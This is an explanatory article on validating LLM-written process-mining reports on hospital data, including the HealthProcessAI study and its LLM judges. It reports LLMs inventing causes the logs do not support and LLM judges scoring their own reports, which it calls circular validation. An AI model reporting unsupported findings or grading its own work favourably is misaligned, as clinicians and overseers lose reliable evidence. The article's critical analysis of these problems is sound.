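# Checking language-model reports on hospital process data before clinical validation: the evidence needed and who should review them

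## From hospital event log to generated report

Process mining methods reconstruct, check or measure a process from the records it leaves. In a hospital, those records come from the electronic patient record, the laboratory system and other software in which staff log events such as a completed triage, a laboratory result or a ward admission. Researchers have applied process mining to such data for more than a decade to find out which routes patients take, where they wait and how often care departs from a guideline. Routine use is rarer, and Munoz-Gama, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Process mining for healthcare*, found no evidence of systematic uptake outside research case studies. One obstacle is that few clinicians know how to read the diagrams and statistics that process mining produces. Researchers have therefore begun to give these results to large language models (LLMs), AI models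 that produce text from a prompt, and ask for a written report.

### Events, cases and traces

Process mining starts from an event log, a table with one row per recorded event. Each row must have a case, usually one patient or one hospital stay, as well as an activity and a time. Other columns, such as the staff member or hospital unit, are optional. The events of one case, in time order, form its trace.

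Hospitals seldom have such a table ready, and the people who build one make judgements that become part of the event log. Ardimento, Bernardi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining*, assembled theirs from six tables covering 4,479 COVID-19 patients. They had to decide which raw records counted as which activity. Where events appeared in an impossible order, such as a discharge before an admission, they filled in the hour from the nearest reliable timestamp.

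The small log below is invented. Six patients come to an emergency department on the same day with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening condition that typically follows an infection. Staff triage them, take a blood culture (a blood sample that the laboratory tests for bacteria), give an antibiotic and move them to a ward. The full log has 29 rows, beginning with "A, arrival, 08:00". The table puts each patient on one line and adds the wait from triage to antibiotic.

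| Patient | Arrival | Triage | Blood culture | Antibiotic | Ward | Triage to antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 08:00 | 08:10 | 08:40 | 08:55 | 11:00 | 45 min |
| B | 09:15 | 09:20 | 09:50 | 10:45 | 13:15 | 85 min |
| C | 10:00 | 10:15 | 11:05 | 10:45 | 12:30 | 30 min |
| D | 11:30 | 11:40 | 12:25 | 13:20 | 16:00 | 100 min |
| E | 13:05 | 13:10 | no record | 13:50 | 15:30 | 40 min |
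| F | 14:20 | 14:40 | 15:10 | 16:30 | 18:00 | 110 min |

Patients A, B, D and F have the same trace: arrival, triage, blood culture, antibiotic, ward. In C's trace the antibiotic comes before the culture, and E's has no culture. The six waits, from shortest to longest, are 30, 40, 45, 85, 100 and 110 minutes, so the median is 65 minutes, halfway between 45 and 85.

This log is small so that anyone can check these figures by hand. Real logs are harder to check this way. *Sepsis Cases* (Mannhardt, 2016), a public log from one hospital, has about 1,000 cases and 15,000 events.

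### The process map

Process discovery means building a model of the process from the log alone, without a prior description of how the process should go. The most common result is a process map, or directly-follows graph. *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) describes how to build one. If the analyst has set thresholds for rare traces and rare activities, the software first drops those that fall below them. It then draws a box for each remaining activity and counts how often one activity comes immediately after another within the same case. Where the count is high enough, it draws an arrow labelled with the count or a time. With no thresholds, the invented log gives seven arrows.

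| Arrow | Patients | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival → triage | 6 | 10 min |
| Triage → blood culture | 4 | 30 min |
| Triage → antibiotic | 2 | 35 min |
| Blood culture → antibiotic | 4 | 55 min |
| Antibiotic → blood culture | 1 | 20 min |
| Antibiotic → ward | 5 | 125 min |
| Blood culture → ward | 1 | 85 min |

This map has arrows in both directions between blood culture and antibiotic because patient C had the two steps in the opposite order from the others. The arrows can look like a loop, as if staff repeated the steps, but no patient had either step twice.

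The time on the arrow from triage to antibiotic is more misleading. It is shown as 35 minutes, but the median wait between those two steps is 65 minutes. The arrow covers only C and E, the two patients who had no other step in between. Van der Aalst warns that the times on a process map cover only cases in which one step directly follows the other, and the error can be large. He simulated 10,000 cases of an office process in which two steps were 3.5 days apart on average. Two commercial tools, with their maps simplified as far as the software allowed, both showed 1.5 days, because the arrow between those steps covered only 2,530 of the cases.

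Simplifying the map can also hide rare behaviour. If an analyst hid every arrow with fewer than two patients, the map would no longer show C's reversed order. Munoz-Gama and colleagues advise against discarding rare behaviour in health data as noise, since it may point to a workaround or a legitimate variation in treatment.

### Conformance checking

Conformance checking compares the recorded traces with a guideline or another model of how care should run. In *Optimizing Sepsis Care through Heuristics Methods in Process Mining*, Bakhshi, Hassannayebi and Sadeghi (2023) checked whether 1,050 sepsis patients at a Dutch regional hospital received an antibiotic within one hour and had their lactic acid measured within three. Suppose the invented department requires an antibiotic within an hour of triage. Three of the six patients (A, C and E) meet this rule, so conformance is 50%.

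A rule that the blood culture must precede the antibiotic is harder to score, because patient E has no culture on record. Of the other five patients, four meet the rule and C breaks it. In *LLM-Orchestrated Conformance Checking in Stroke Care Without Computer-Interpretable Guidelines*, Leonardi, Montani and colleagues (2026) allow three verdicts for each patient and rule: conformant, not conformant and not applicable. "Not applicable" covers, among other things, a rule about a procedure that the patient did not have. On that reading, E is excluded and conformance is four in five, or 80%. An analyst who counts the missing culture as a breach gets four in six, or 67%. Both figures are defensible, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell how the missing culture was counted.

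A deviation in the log also does not prove a deviation in care. Ardimento and colleagues found no recorded emergency visit for some of the COVID-19 patients they studied, and could not tell whether the visit never happened or staff had failed to register it. The same doubt applies to E's blood culture. C's reversed order might be the result of late data entry. Munoz-Gama and colleagues describe nurses who note vital signs on paper and enter them later in the shift, and a culture entered twenty minutes late would look the same in the log as C's. Even a real deviation may be good care, because clinicians sometimes have sound reasons to depart from a protocol for a particular patient.

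### Why hospitals want a written report

Two of the best-known process-mining tools, PM4PY and bupaR, are libraries for Python and R. Illueca-Fernandez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthProcessAI*, cite the programming skill needed to use these libraries as a reason for having LLMs write up the results. Commercial products such as Disco and Celonis require no programming, but the user still has to understand the process map.

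Maps of real care are often hard to understand. Patients differ and several things happen at once, so the diagram fills with arrows and becomes what the field calls a spaghetti model. Van der Aalst's simulated process had only seven activities, yet its unfiltered map was almost fully connected. *Temporal topic model for clinical pathway mining from electronic medical records* also describes such maps as hard for clinical experts to understand. Few studies have tested this directly with hospital staff. The closest is *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects*, in which healthcare professionals needed extra explanation before they could comment on diagrams of their own work. Those diagrams were not process maps, so the evidence is indirect.

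*Healthcare trajectories of aging individuals during their last year of life* concludes that process mining is simple to implement, despite some visual limitations. The researchers made the maps themselves, so their conclusion doesn't show how well a ward manager would cope with one.

There is also demand for more than legible output. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) argues that discovered models seldom lead to operational change on their own, and that a redesign needs figures on where time is lost, which patients suffer most and what target to aim for. Ardimento and colleagues end their study with a list that pairs each finding with an action and indicators to track. An LLM can produce such a list in seconds, which is a large part of its appeal.

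### A generated report, sentence by sentence

Researchers already prompt LLMs for several kinds of statement at once. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*, van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh (2025) told their LLM to describe the process, identify bottlenecks and suggest improvements. Their logs came from a simulated workshop, but the same prompt would suit an emergency department. An LLM given the invented sepsis log might write the report below. The right-hand column shows whether each sentence restates the data, explains them or recommends action.

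| Sentence in the report | Kind |
|---|---|
| Six patients with suspected sepsis came through the department, and all six received an antibiotic. | Restates |
| The median wait from triage to antibiotic was 65 minutes, and three patients waited more than an hour. | Restates |
| One patient had no blood culture. | Restates |
| Patients who had a blood culture first waited longer, because staff held back the antibiotic until they had taken the sample. | Restates, then explains |
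| Low nurse staffing in the afternoon added to the delays for patients D and F. | Explains |
| The department should give the antibiotic at triage, without waiting for the blood culture. | Recommends |

The log determines whether a sentence that restates it is correct. Someone with the 29 rows and a calculator can confirm the 65 minutes without medical knowledge. The wording still matters, because "one patient had no blood culture" claims more than the data, which support only "the log contains no blood culture for one patient".

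Some sentences in a report explain why something happened, but a log of times and activities can rarely establish a cause. The first part of the sentence about held-back antibiotics is factual. The four patients who had a culture first waited 45 to 110 minutes, and the other two waited 30 and 40. Everything after "because" is conjecture, and the log contains some evidence against it. Those four patients waited a median of 55 minutes more after staff had taken the sample, and the sampling cannot explain that delay. Staff may have treated C and E faster because they looked sicker. Similarly, Ardimento and colleagues found higher mortality among patients whose vital signs staff checked more than six times a day, and attributed it to those patients being more unstable in the first place. LLMs may also be particularly weak at explanation. Van Oerle and colleagues cite work by Kubrak and colleagues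 in which LLM-written explanations helped people understand process monitoring but often failed to address the "why".

A recommendation requires a sound explanation and knowledge of what else the change would affect, what it would cost and whom it might harm. Giving the antibiotic at triage would shorten the wait, but it would also make the blood culture less likely to detect the bacterium, a trade-off the log does not record. Clinicians need the culture result to choose the right drug for the following days.

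The sentence about nurse staffing has a different fault. The log has no staffing data, so the LLM supplied the cause itself. This is a hallucination, meaning a statement in a generated report that its source data do not support. A hallucination can still be true. The department may have been short of nurses that afternoon, but nobody could learn that from these 29 events, and patient E, who arrived just after one o'clock, waited only 40 minutes. Hallucinations can also occur in sentences that restate the log, as a wrong count or an invented patient, and are easier to catch there.

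### Technical and clinical validation

How much the published test results for such tools show depends on what the developers tested. Technical validation is evidence that the software runs and produces consistent output in the intended form. For the sepsis report, that would mean entering the log many times and checking that each run produces a report with the right headings and much the same content. A tool could pass this test even if every report named nurse staffing as the cause.

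Clinical validation is evidence, judged against clinical reality, that the output is accurate and fit for its stated use. Here somebody would have to check the staff rota, ask the laboratory whether E had a culture after all, and ask emergency clinicians whether the advice on antibiotics is safe. Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues make the same distinction for their own software, which they describe as technically validated but a research tool until clinical studies are complete. Partial checks are also possible. Leonardi and colleagues used an LLM to turn the discharge letters of 463 stroke patients into traces, and had medical experts check a random fifth of them. That is clinical evidence about the traces, but not about a narrative that another LLM might write from them.

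A hospital with a report generated by a tool that has not been clinically validated therefore needs to decide what evidence is enough for how it plans to use the report, and who should check it. Changing when patients get antibiotics requires far more evidence than opening a staff discussion about waiting times. An analyst with access to the log can confirm the 65-minute median, but people who know how the department works day to day should judge whether blood cultures really delay treatment.

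## What the main published test measured, and what agreement between models proves

The main published test of LLM-written process-mining reports in health care is HealthProcessAI (Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues, January 2026). Eight LLMs wrote reports on sepsis and kidney disease, and seven LLMs then scored them. The best model averaged 3.72 out of 4. No clinician reviewed the reports, so the scores are evidence of how LLMs rate such reports, but only very indirect evidence of whether the reports are right.

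### What the models received

HealthProcessAI is a pipeline, a chain of programs in which each step works on the output of the one before. The first step loads the event log and removes faulty records, such as a discharge dated before the admission or a body temperature above 45 °C. The second builds a process map with PM4PY or bupaR. An LLM then receives the map and the table of counts and times behind it, and writes a report. Another step merges the reports of several LLMs into one. The design also includes conformance checking and prediction, but the team didn't evaluate either.

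The LLM receives only aggregated results, not patient records. This protects privacy but limits what the LLM can get right. For example, an LLM could not work out the true median wait for an antibiotic from the process map of the invented sepsis log.

The prompt has five parts:

- a role: a process-mining analyst who works in epidemiology and can explain data to clinicians
- a task: turning the supplied table and map into a report
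- context: who will read the report, and how patients can move between disease states
- an output format of six sections, from an executive summary to a conclusion
- quality criteria, such as a professional tone and the use of bullet points

One of the six required sections is "Hypothesis Generation", so the prompt requires explanations, which a log can rarely support. To limit hallucination, the prompt for the sepsis data also includes an instruction to use only the supplied data and a list of the states a patient can be in: low, normal or high temperature, infection, and sepsis. The list makes the LLM less likely to invent a sixth state. Only the instruction guards against invented causes, and an LLM may not follow it.

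The team ran the pipeline on four cases.

| Case | Source | What the map tracks | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Infection | Intensive care units in three hospital systems | Temperature, white blood cell count, sepsis | 7,131 |
| II. Organ damage | Same | Blood-test signs of heart, kidney and liver damage, sepsis | 771 |
| III. Kidney function | Blood-test database in Stockholm | Stages of kidney function in users of two kinds of stomach-acid drug | 11,486 and 557 |
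| IV. Kidney outcomes | Same | A 30% loss of kidney function, dialysis or transplant, and death, in users of the same drugs | not stated |

The intensive-care data come from a public competition dataset with hourly measurements. The team reused tables from its earlier papers for the kidney cases. In Case I, the 7,131 patients followed 5,884 different traces, so a map with seven kinds of event greatly condenses their histories.

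Most "events" in these cases are changes in the patient's condition, such as a temperature rising above 37.5 °C. None of the maps shows how long patients wait for triage, a test or a bed. The test therefore did not cover using an LLM to report on waiting times in a hospital's emergency department.

### The rubric and the scores

The judges scored each report from 1 to 4 on six criteria. The rubric also names a way to validate each criterion.

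| Criterion | Weight | Validation method named |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 25% | Expert clinical review |
| Process mining understanding | 20% | Technical validation |
| Actionable insights | 20% | Implementation assessment |
| Statistical interpretation | 15% | Statistical validation |
| Structure and clarity | 10% | Communication analysis |
| Evidence-based reasoning | 10% | Evidence synthesis evaluation |

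LLMs scored all six criteria, even though "expert clinical review" is listed as the method for the most heavily weighted one. Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues explain in a note to the paper's 2025 preprint that the listed methods are meant for future clinical studies.

The team set the weights themselves and plan to test them with clinicians. Clinical accuracy has the largest weight, but only a quarter of the total. A report with the lowest mark for clinical accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 3.25 (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4). Five of the eight models had average scores below that.

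| Model | Mean score | Lowest and highest case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet-4 | 3.72 | 3.56–3.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 3.20–3.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 3.35 | 3.06–3.61 |
| Grok-4 | 3.15 | 3.07–3.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 2.85–3.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.10 | 2.74–3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 3.02 | 2.75–3.17 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 2.54 | 2.32–2.76 |

Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues had only four cases per model and did not test the differences between models for significance. The 95% confidence intervals for Claude (3.51–3.93) and Gemini (3.15–3.75) overlap, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Gemma's last place looks firmer because its interval ends at 2.83. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well write better reports. Repeating the test with newer models and judges would still leave the reports without a clinical check.

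The paper contradicts itself in several places. The number of reports is 32 in the abstract (eight models times four cases) but 20 in the results and limitations (five models times four cases). The preprint covered five models and 20 reports, so the team probably added three models for the journal version without updating every count. The discussion also gives the top two scores as out of 5, although the scale ends at 4.

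A more serious contradiction is about who agreed with whom. In the discussion, the team report "high concordance with expert reviewers" and cite a kappa of 0.63, a measure of agreement explained below. In the limitations, they say that 0.63 measures consistency between LLM judges and that no clinical expert validated the output. The preprint has the same problem with a kappa of 0.87, which Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues describe as agreement with "expert clinical reviewers" in the methods and as agreement between automated evaluators in the limitations. The limitations are almost certainly right, because the team say elsewhere in both versions that no clinician assessed the reports. But someone who quotes only the discussion, for example in a business case, would misrepresent agreement among LLMs as a medical endorsement.

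The team write that Gemini 2.5 was the only model that did not hallucinate, but they give no count and do not explain who looked for hallucinations or how. The same remark appears in the preprint, so it may not cover the three models added later, but it does cover Claude Sonnet-4, whose reports the judges scored highest. If the remark is correct, those reports contained at least one hallucination, and a model can score highly on this rubric while making statements that the data do not support.

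### What a kappa of 0.63 measures

Two judges who hand out verdicts at random will sometimes agree. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the share of verdicts on which judges agree, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides the result by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The team used Fleiss's kappa, which extends the measure to more than two judges. If chance agreement were 40%, for example, a kappa of 0.63 would mean that the judges agreed about 78% of the time. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Fleiss's kappa treats scores of 3 and 4 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 4, so the judges' scores may have been closer than 0.63 suggests.

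The formula has no term for whether a statement is true. Suppose three LLM judges check four statements about the invented sepsis department using only the process map.

| Statement | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | According to the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median wait from triage to antibiotic was 35 minutes. | true | true | true | false |
| Half of the patients waited more than an hour from triage to antibiotic. | false | false | false | true |
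| Staff repeated the blood culture for some patients. | true | true | true | false |
| No patient had the same step twice. | false | false | false | true |

The judges all misread the 35 minutes on the arrow as the whole wait, and the arrows in both directions as a loop. Each labels two statements true and two false, so chance agreement is 50%. Observed agreement is 100%, and kappa is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1. But every verdict is wrong, so observed agreement between each judge and the log is zero, and kappa is −1.

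A low kappa would have shown that some of the judges were wrong, because contradictory verdicts can't all be correct. Even with a high kappa, the judges could all be making the same mistakes, so somebody has to check their verdicts against the log or a clinician's judgement.

Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92. Their formula treats the four cases as the items, so alpha measures whether a model that scores well in one case also scores well in the others. They call this test–retest reliability, but that term refers to whether repeated scoring gives much the same result. The preprint gives the same 0.92, although it used a different set of judges.

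### Seven judges are not seven independent opinions

The judges were Claude Sonnet-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen-2.5-72b and Gemma-2-27b. All seven had also written reports, so each scored its own reports as well as the other models'. The same training shapes what an LLM writes and what it rates highly, so a judge may well favour its own reports.

Self-scoring probably did not decide the ranking, because each of the seven judges supplies only a seventh of the average. Even if Claude gave its own reports a perfect 4, the other six judges must have given them about 3.67 on average, which is still above Gemini's overall 3.49.

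The project's website has a results page, *Case Description*, with scores for 20 reports, where they are described as "an objective baseline assessment". A single judge, Claude, gave all the scores. Claude gave its own reports 3.83 in all four cases, with the same six marks each time, and no other model had a higher average. The page's rubric also differs from the paper's. It has no weights, and one of its six criteria is innovation, which rewards "novel clinical insights beyond standard practice". The reports are supposed to stay within an event log, so such an insight may be a hallucination.

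The team could easily remove self-scoring by dropping each judge's marks for its own reports. Errors that the judges share are much harder to deal with. Suppose each of seven judges has a 30% chance of accepting a certain false sentence. If their mistakes are independent, all seven will accept it about once in 4,600 times. If they have all learned the same mistaken association from similar training texts, all seven will accept it 30% of the time, and the last six judges add nothing to the first. The sentence about low nurse staffing in the invented report could well be such an error. Staff shortages are a familiar explanation for delays in emergency departments, so any model trained on texts about these delays would rate it as plausible.

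Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge both problems, warning of "circular validation", in which AI systems assess other AI systems without human verification, and noting that current LLMs share some training data, which could bias them all in the same direction. They think using several judges reduces the effect of any single model's quirks. That seems right, but using several judges only helps with errors that differ from model to model.

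The judges' behaviour also seems to depend on the set-up. The team excluded an eighth judge, Llama, because it gave every report the same score. In the preprint they had excluded GPT-4.1 for the same reason, but it is one of the seven judges in the journal version. A hospital planning to use an LLM judge should at least check that it scores good reports higher than bad ones, for instance by planting errors in a few.

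### Merging several models' reports

To protect against the errors of single models, the pipeline merges reports by five of the LLMs, keeping the findings they share and recording where they differ. The team report 85% agreement on major findings and treat this as support for the method, but they do not define a major finding or explain how they counted agreement. They also say the merged reports outperformed those of individual models, but their table of scores covers only the individual models.

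Merging the reports should help with random errors. If one model miscopies a count, the other four will probably have it right, and a reviewer can see where to check. Merging cannot help much when the models make the same mistake, and in this test they had the same table, the same prompt and overlapping training data. According to *Case Description*, Claude wrote one of the five reports and also merged them.

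Some of the merged findings look doubtful even without the data. Those for Case I include 14,940 transitions from normal to high temperature, but elsewhere the paper gives 14,940 as the number of transitions into infection with high temperature, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. For Case IV, the models agreed on worse outcomes "in sepsis survivors", but the team describe that cohort as people who had started one of two kinds of stomach-acid drug, with no mention of sepsis.

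Merging reports can also make a correct objection less prominent. The shared finding in Case IV was that one kind of drug was associated with worse kidney outcomes, and the listed implications include "deprescribing protocols", which means taking patients off the drug. Only DeepSeek and Gemini analyzed confounding, the possibility that patients on that drug were already different from the others. The summary lists their objection under "unique model insights", though it may be the most important point in the report for a clinician. A reviewer with reports from several models should therefore read the disagreements first, but still read the findings on which all the models agree.

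### How LLM judges compare with clinicians

Other researchers have compared LLM judges with clinicians directly, and some of the judges did well. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford and colleagues (2025) had GPT-o3-mini score LLM-written summaries of patient records on nine quality attributes, using an instrument that had already proved reliable with human raters. The model's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of experts, where 1 would mean identical scores. It took 22 seconds per summary, while the experts took ten minutes. *Artificial Authority* (2026), a review of LLM judges in health care, reports that GPT-4o and some other models in the same study became worse judges when the prompt included worked examples, so good results with one prompt may not carry over to another.

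*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test on real exchanges between patients and an AI system that answered questions about their surgery. Physicians and the LLM judge sorted the exchanges into the same four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852, and the judge was neither more lenient nor stricter overall than the physicians.

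Results are more mixed in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (2026), a study of LLM answers to questions about eye conditions. An LLM judge, a senior ophthalmologist and a resident (a doctor in specialist training) rated the same 640 items. The table gives the kappa for each pair of raters.

| Criterion | Judge and senior doctor | Judge and resident | The two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
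| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

On accuracy and empathy, the judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other, but on completeness it agreed less. Rating completeness requires noticing what is missing, which matters a great deal in process-mining reports. For example, a report that correctly copies the time on an arrow from the map is still misleading if it leaves out how few patients the arrow covers.

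None of these studies tested reports on process maps. The nearest comparison is *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026), which used LLMs to turn hospital discharge summaries into timelines of dated events, similar to an event log. The system produced 15,891 events from 52 summaries, most of them about 1,800 words or shorter. Human annotators, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, checked every event and corrected 629 errors. The team then compared the annotators' findings with those of an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

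The kappa between the judge and the human review was 0.655. This is close to HealthProcessAI's 0.63, but it is much stronger evidence because it compares the judge with people. The overall figure doesn't show that agreement was much higher on easy verdicts than on hard ones. Only about 4% of events contained an error. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.986 for correct events and 0.669 for errors.

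The totals for timing errors were even closer, with 608 found by people and 602 by the judge, but these were partly different errors, so comparing only the totals would make the judge look almost perfect. In 175 cases the system had assigned a date to something it should have marked only as earlier than the admission, mostly medicines that patients already took at home. The judge missed 169 of these cases. In a process map, this error could make a long-standing prescription look like a treatment that began on the day of admission.

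When the judge assessed short narrative summaries written from the timelines, however, it flagged too many errors. The annotators upheld only 39 of its 262 flags. One summary accounted for 100 of the flags, and only five of those were real errors. Because the annotators worked from the judge's list, these numbers are little help in estimating how many errors the judge missed. The judge still ranked the summaries well, with a correlation of 0.77 between its error counts and the annotators'. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge is suitable for triage and ranking, but that nobody should report its error counts as validated error rates.

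The team did not use the LLM judge to check for hallucinations. To identify a hallucination, a reviewer must establish that nothing in the source supports the statement, and earlier research had found even strong LLMs unreliable at this. Unsupported claims in clinical text can be subtle and plausible, and any that the judge missed would have entered the reference data that the team wanted to treat as correct. People therefore checked all 15,891 events and found seven hallucinations, mostly medicines and laboratory values with details that were not in the discharge summary.

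Agreement is a poor measure when hallucinations are this rare. A judge that declared every event free of hallucination would have agreed with the human reviewers 99.96% of the time, yet it would have found none of the seven hallucinations and had a kappa of zero. A supplier who advertises a high rate of agreement on hallucinations should also state how many there were and how many the judge caught.

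### Automated scoring as a first screen

Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues argue that automated scoring is practical because LLM judges can read every report that every model produces while a tool is in development, which experts cannot do. They present their scores as a baseline and an initial quality assessment, and want experts to review a subset of the reports later. Each report cost between $0.001 and $1.13 to write, depending on the model, so a hospital could produce far more drafts than its clinicians have time to read.

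The comparisons with clinicians partly support using language-model judges for screening. A judge that ranks texts well can help an analyst choose between models or prompts and remove the weakest drafts before clinicians see them. In HealthProcessAI, Gemma averaged below 2.8 in all four cases, while Claude averaged above 3.5 in each. That gap is a reasonable basis for dropping Gemma before any doctor reads its reports.

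The case for approving a particular report is much weaker. In the *CliniCIRCA* summaries, a reviewer had to read nearly seven flags to find one real error. On the timelines, the judge missed almost all errors of one kind, so a reviewer could not have relied on the unflagged parts either. A low score is a good reason to send a report back, but a report with a high score still needs the same checks as an unscored one.

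Even for ranking, the judge needs testing on the kind of report it will score. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (2026) points out that hospital governance bodies may consult judges' scores when they select models, and that a judge's agreement with experts may vary with the task, the model, the prompt and the criteria. A judge that does well on answers about eye conditions may therefore do badly on process maps.

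Zhang and colleagues took two precautions that a hospital could copy. First, they calibrated their LLM judge against expert scores before using it to choose among eleven models. The judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, and both came from the same company. Second, they therefore also compared the models without an LLM judge, by measuring how closely the medical concepts in each timeline matched those in the source. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first again. For process-mining reports, the equivalent of this second check would be a script that recalculates each figure from the log.

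HealthProcessAI's judges have not been calibrated this way. In February 2026, *Case Description* still listed the expert evaluation as in progress and showed no expert scores.

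## Deciding what the report is for and whether medical device law applies

Before anyone checks a generated report, the hospital should write down what people may do with it, because a statement that is harmless in one use can be dangerous in another. For an analyst, "patients who had a blood culture first waited longer" is a reason to look at the log again. For a group rewriting the sepsis protocol, it could become a reason to stop taking cultures first. The use also matters legally, because regulators in the US, the EU and the UK decide whether software is a medical device mainly from its intended purpose, the use its maker states for it.

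### Four steps of use

The possible uses of a report form a scale with four steps, shown here for the invented sepsis report.

| Step | What people do with the report | What a wrong sentence can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploring data | An analyst decides which delays to look at in the log | Hours on a false lead, or a real delay that nobody looks at |
| 2. Choosing service improvements | Managers pay for an extra nurse in the afternoon | Money and staff go to the wrong problem |
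| 3. Changing a care pathway | Clinicians start giving the antibiotic at triage | Worse care for every later patient with suspected sepsis |
| 4. Advising on an individual patient | A doctor treats a patient sooner or later because of the report | Harm to that patient, perhaps within hours |

Each step leaves fewer chances to catch an error before it affects a patient. At step 1 somebody still has to open the log, and at step 2 a committee has to review the budget. At step 4 the only safeguard may be one doctor with a few minutes to check the output.

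Errors at step 3 can be the hardest to notice. If the department gave the antibiotic at triage, the next process map would show shorter waits and the change would look like a success. The map would not show blood cultures that failed to detect the bacterium, because the log has no column for them. Such an error could also harm more people than a wrong warning about one patient, although device law is usually stricter about the warning.

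Two sentences are enough to state a permitted use. For the sepsis report, they might be: "The sepsis improvement group may use this report to choose which delays to examine in the event log. Nobody may use it to change treatment or decide any patient's care."

### Exploring data before validation

The best argument for using unvalidated reports at step 1 is that the output is only a list of things to check. If the report gives a wrong median, the analyst finds out on opening the log and has lost an hour. The realistic alternative is often a process map that few people on the ward can read correctly. Unnoticed delays also harm patients while the hospital waits for a validation study. That study will need examples of real reports and their errors, which early use can supply. LLMs also change so quickly that a hospital waiting for full validation of one model may get it after the supplier has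 moved to another.

The case for waiting is that even an exploratory report affects which problems a hospital investigates. An analyst can check a false sentence against the log, but nothing prompts them to look for a delay the report never mentions. In the invented department, if a report gave nurse staffing as the cause of delays, the improvement group could spend a month on the staff rota while nobody asked why patients still waited for an antibiotic after staff had taken the culture.

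The argument for early use also assumes that somebody checks the reports, but people who can work with event logs are scarce. Nobody has published an error rate for these reports either. If one lead in ten is false, checking them is a good use of an analyst's time, but if six in ten are, the analyst would do better to start from the log. Finally, people can copy a paragraph from a report into a slide, and then into a business case, without the note saying "for exploration only".

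Early use seems defensible if the readers have the log and time to use it, treat every explanation as unconfirmed, and keep the report within the group. Having an analyst also look through the log without the report, at least for the longest waits, reduces the risk that the group misses something. A hospital with nobody to do this work should wait. This argument doesn't extend to steps 3 and 4, because it assumes that errors do little harm and are easy to reverse.

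### United States: administrative support and decision support

In December 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. One of the two relevant exclusions covers software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility". The statute, reproduced in *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) by the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists examples including business analytics, information about patient populations, admissions, population health management and laboratory workflow. A report on waiting times for hospital managers fits this list well. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for software makers, gives the result "likely not a device" if they answer "yes" to the question about administrative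 support.

The exclusion applies to each function of a product separately, so a supplier cannot exempt a patient alarm by putting it in the same program as a waiting-time dashboard. For example, the FDA treats the workflow functions of laboratory systems as administrative, but a function that analyses data from a medical device to flag an out-of-range value is still a device. The agency can also bring excluded software back under device law if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. Its explanation of administrative support is mostly about laboratory systems and does not address a report that begins with waiting times and ends by recommending a treatment.

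Such a recommendation might instead come under the exclusion for clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide about care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the agency's reading of the four criteria in the statute. The guidance is not binding, and it differs from a version issued on 6 January only by a minor correction. Software must meet all four criteria to escape device regulation:

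1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements of the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
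4. It lets that professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Process miners use "pattern" to mean a recurring sequence of activities, but the FDA uses it to mean repeated measurements of a signal. The times at which staff took a culture and gave an antibiotic are not measurements of the body, so the invented log raises no difficulty under the first criterion. A log of patients' physical condition may raise one. Vital signs taken at separate appointments generally do not form a pattern, and software that interprets a daily blood panel can also meet the criterion. But hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings count as a pattern when they are analysed for signs that a patient is deteriorating, even if the software takes them from the patient's record.

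HealthProcessAI's two sepsis cases used hourly intensive-care data. A report of these data that only counts how many patients moved from one state to another may still qualify as information about patient populations. If a later version used the same data to warn about a particular patient, that function would probably fail the first criterion.

Under the second criterion, "other medical information" means published studies, guidelines and information independently verified to a similar standard. Unchecked findings from a hospital's own log, written up by an LLM, do not obviously qualify.

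The third criterion excludes software that directs what a professional does. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software otherwise meets the criteria. One example is a program that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, for a professional to review. The same program for acute back pain after an injury is a device, because those patients may need immediate treatment.

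The recommendation must also go to a health professional, meaning someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care. If a report is for a general manager without a clinical licence, its maker therefore cannot rely on this exclusion and would have to argue that the software is administrative.

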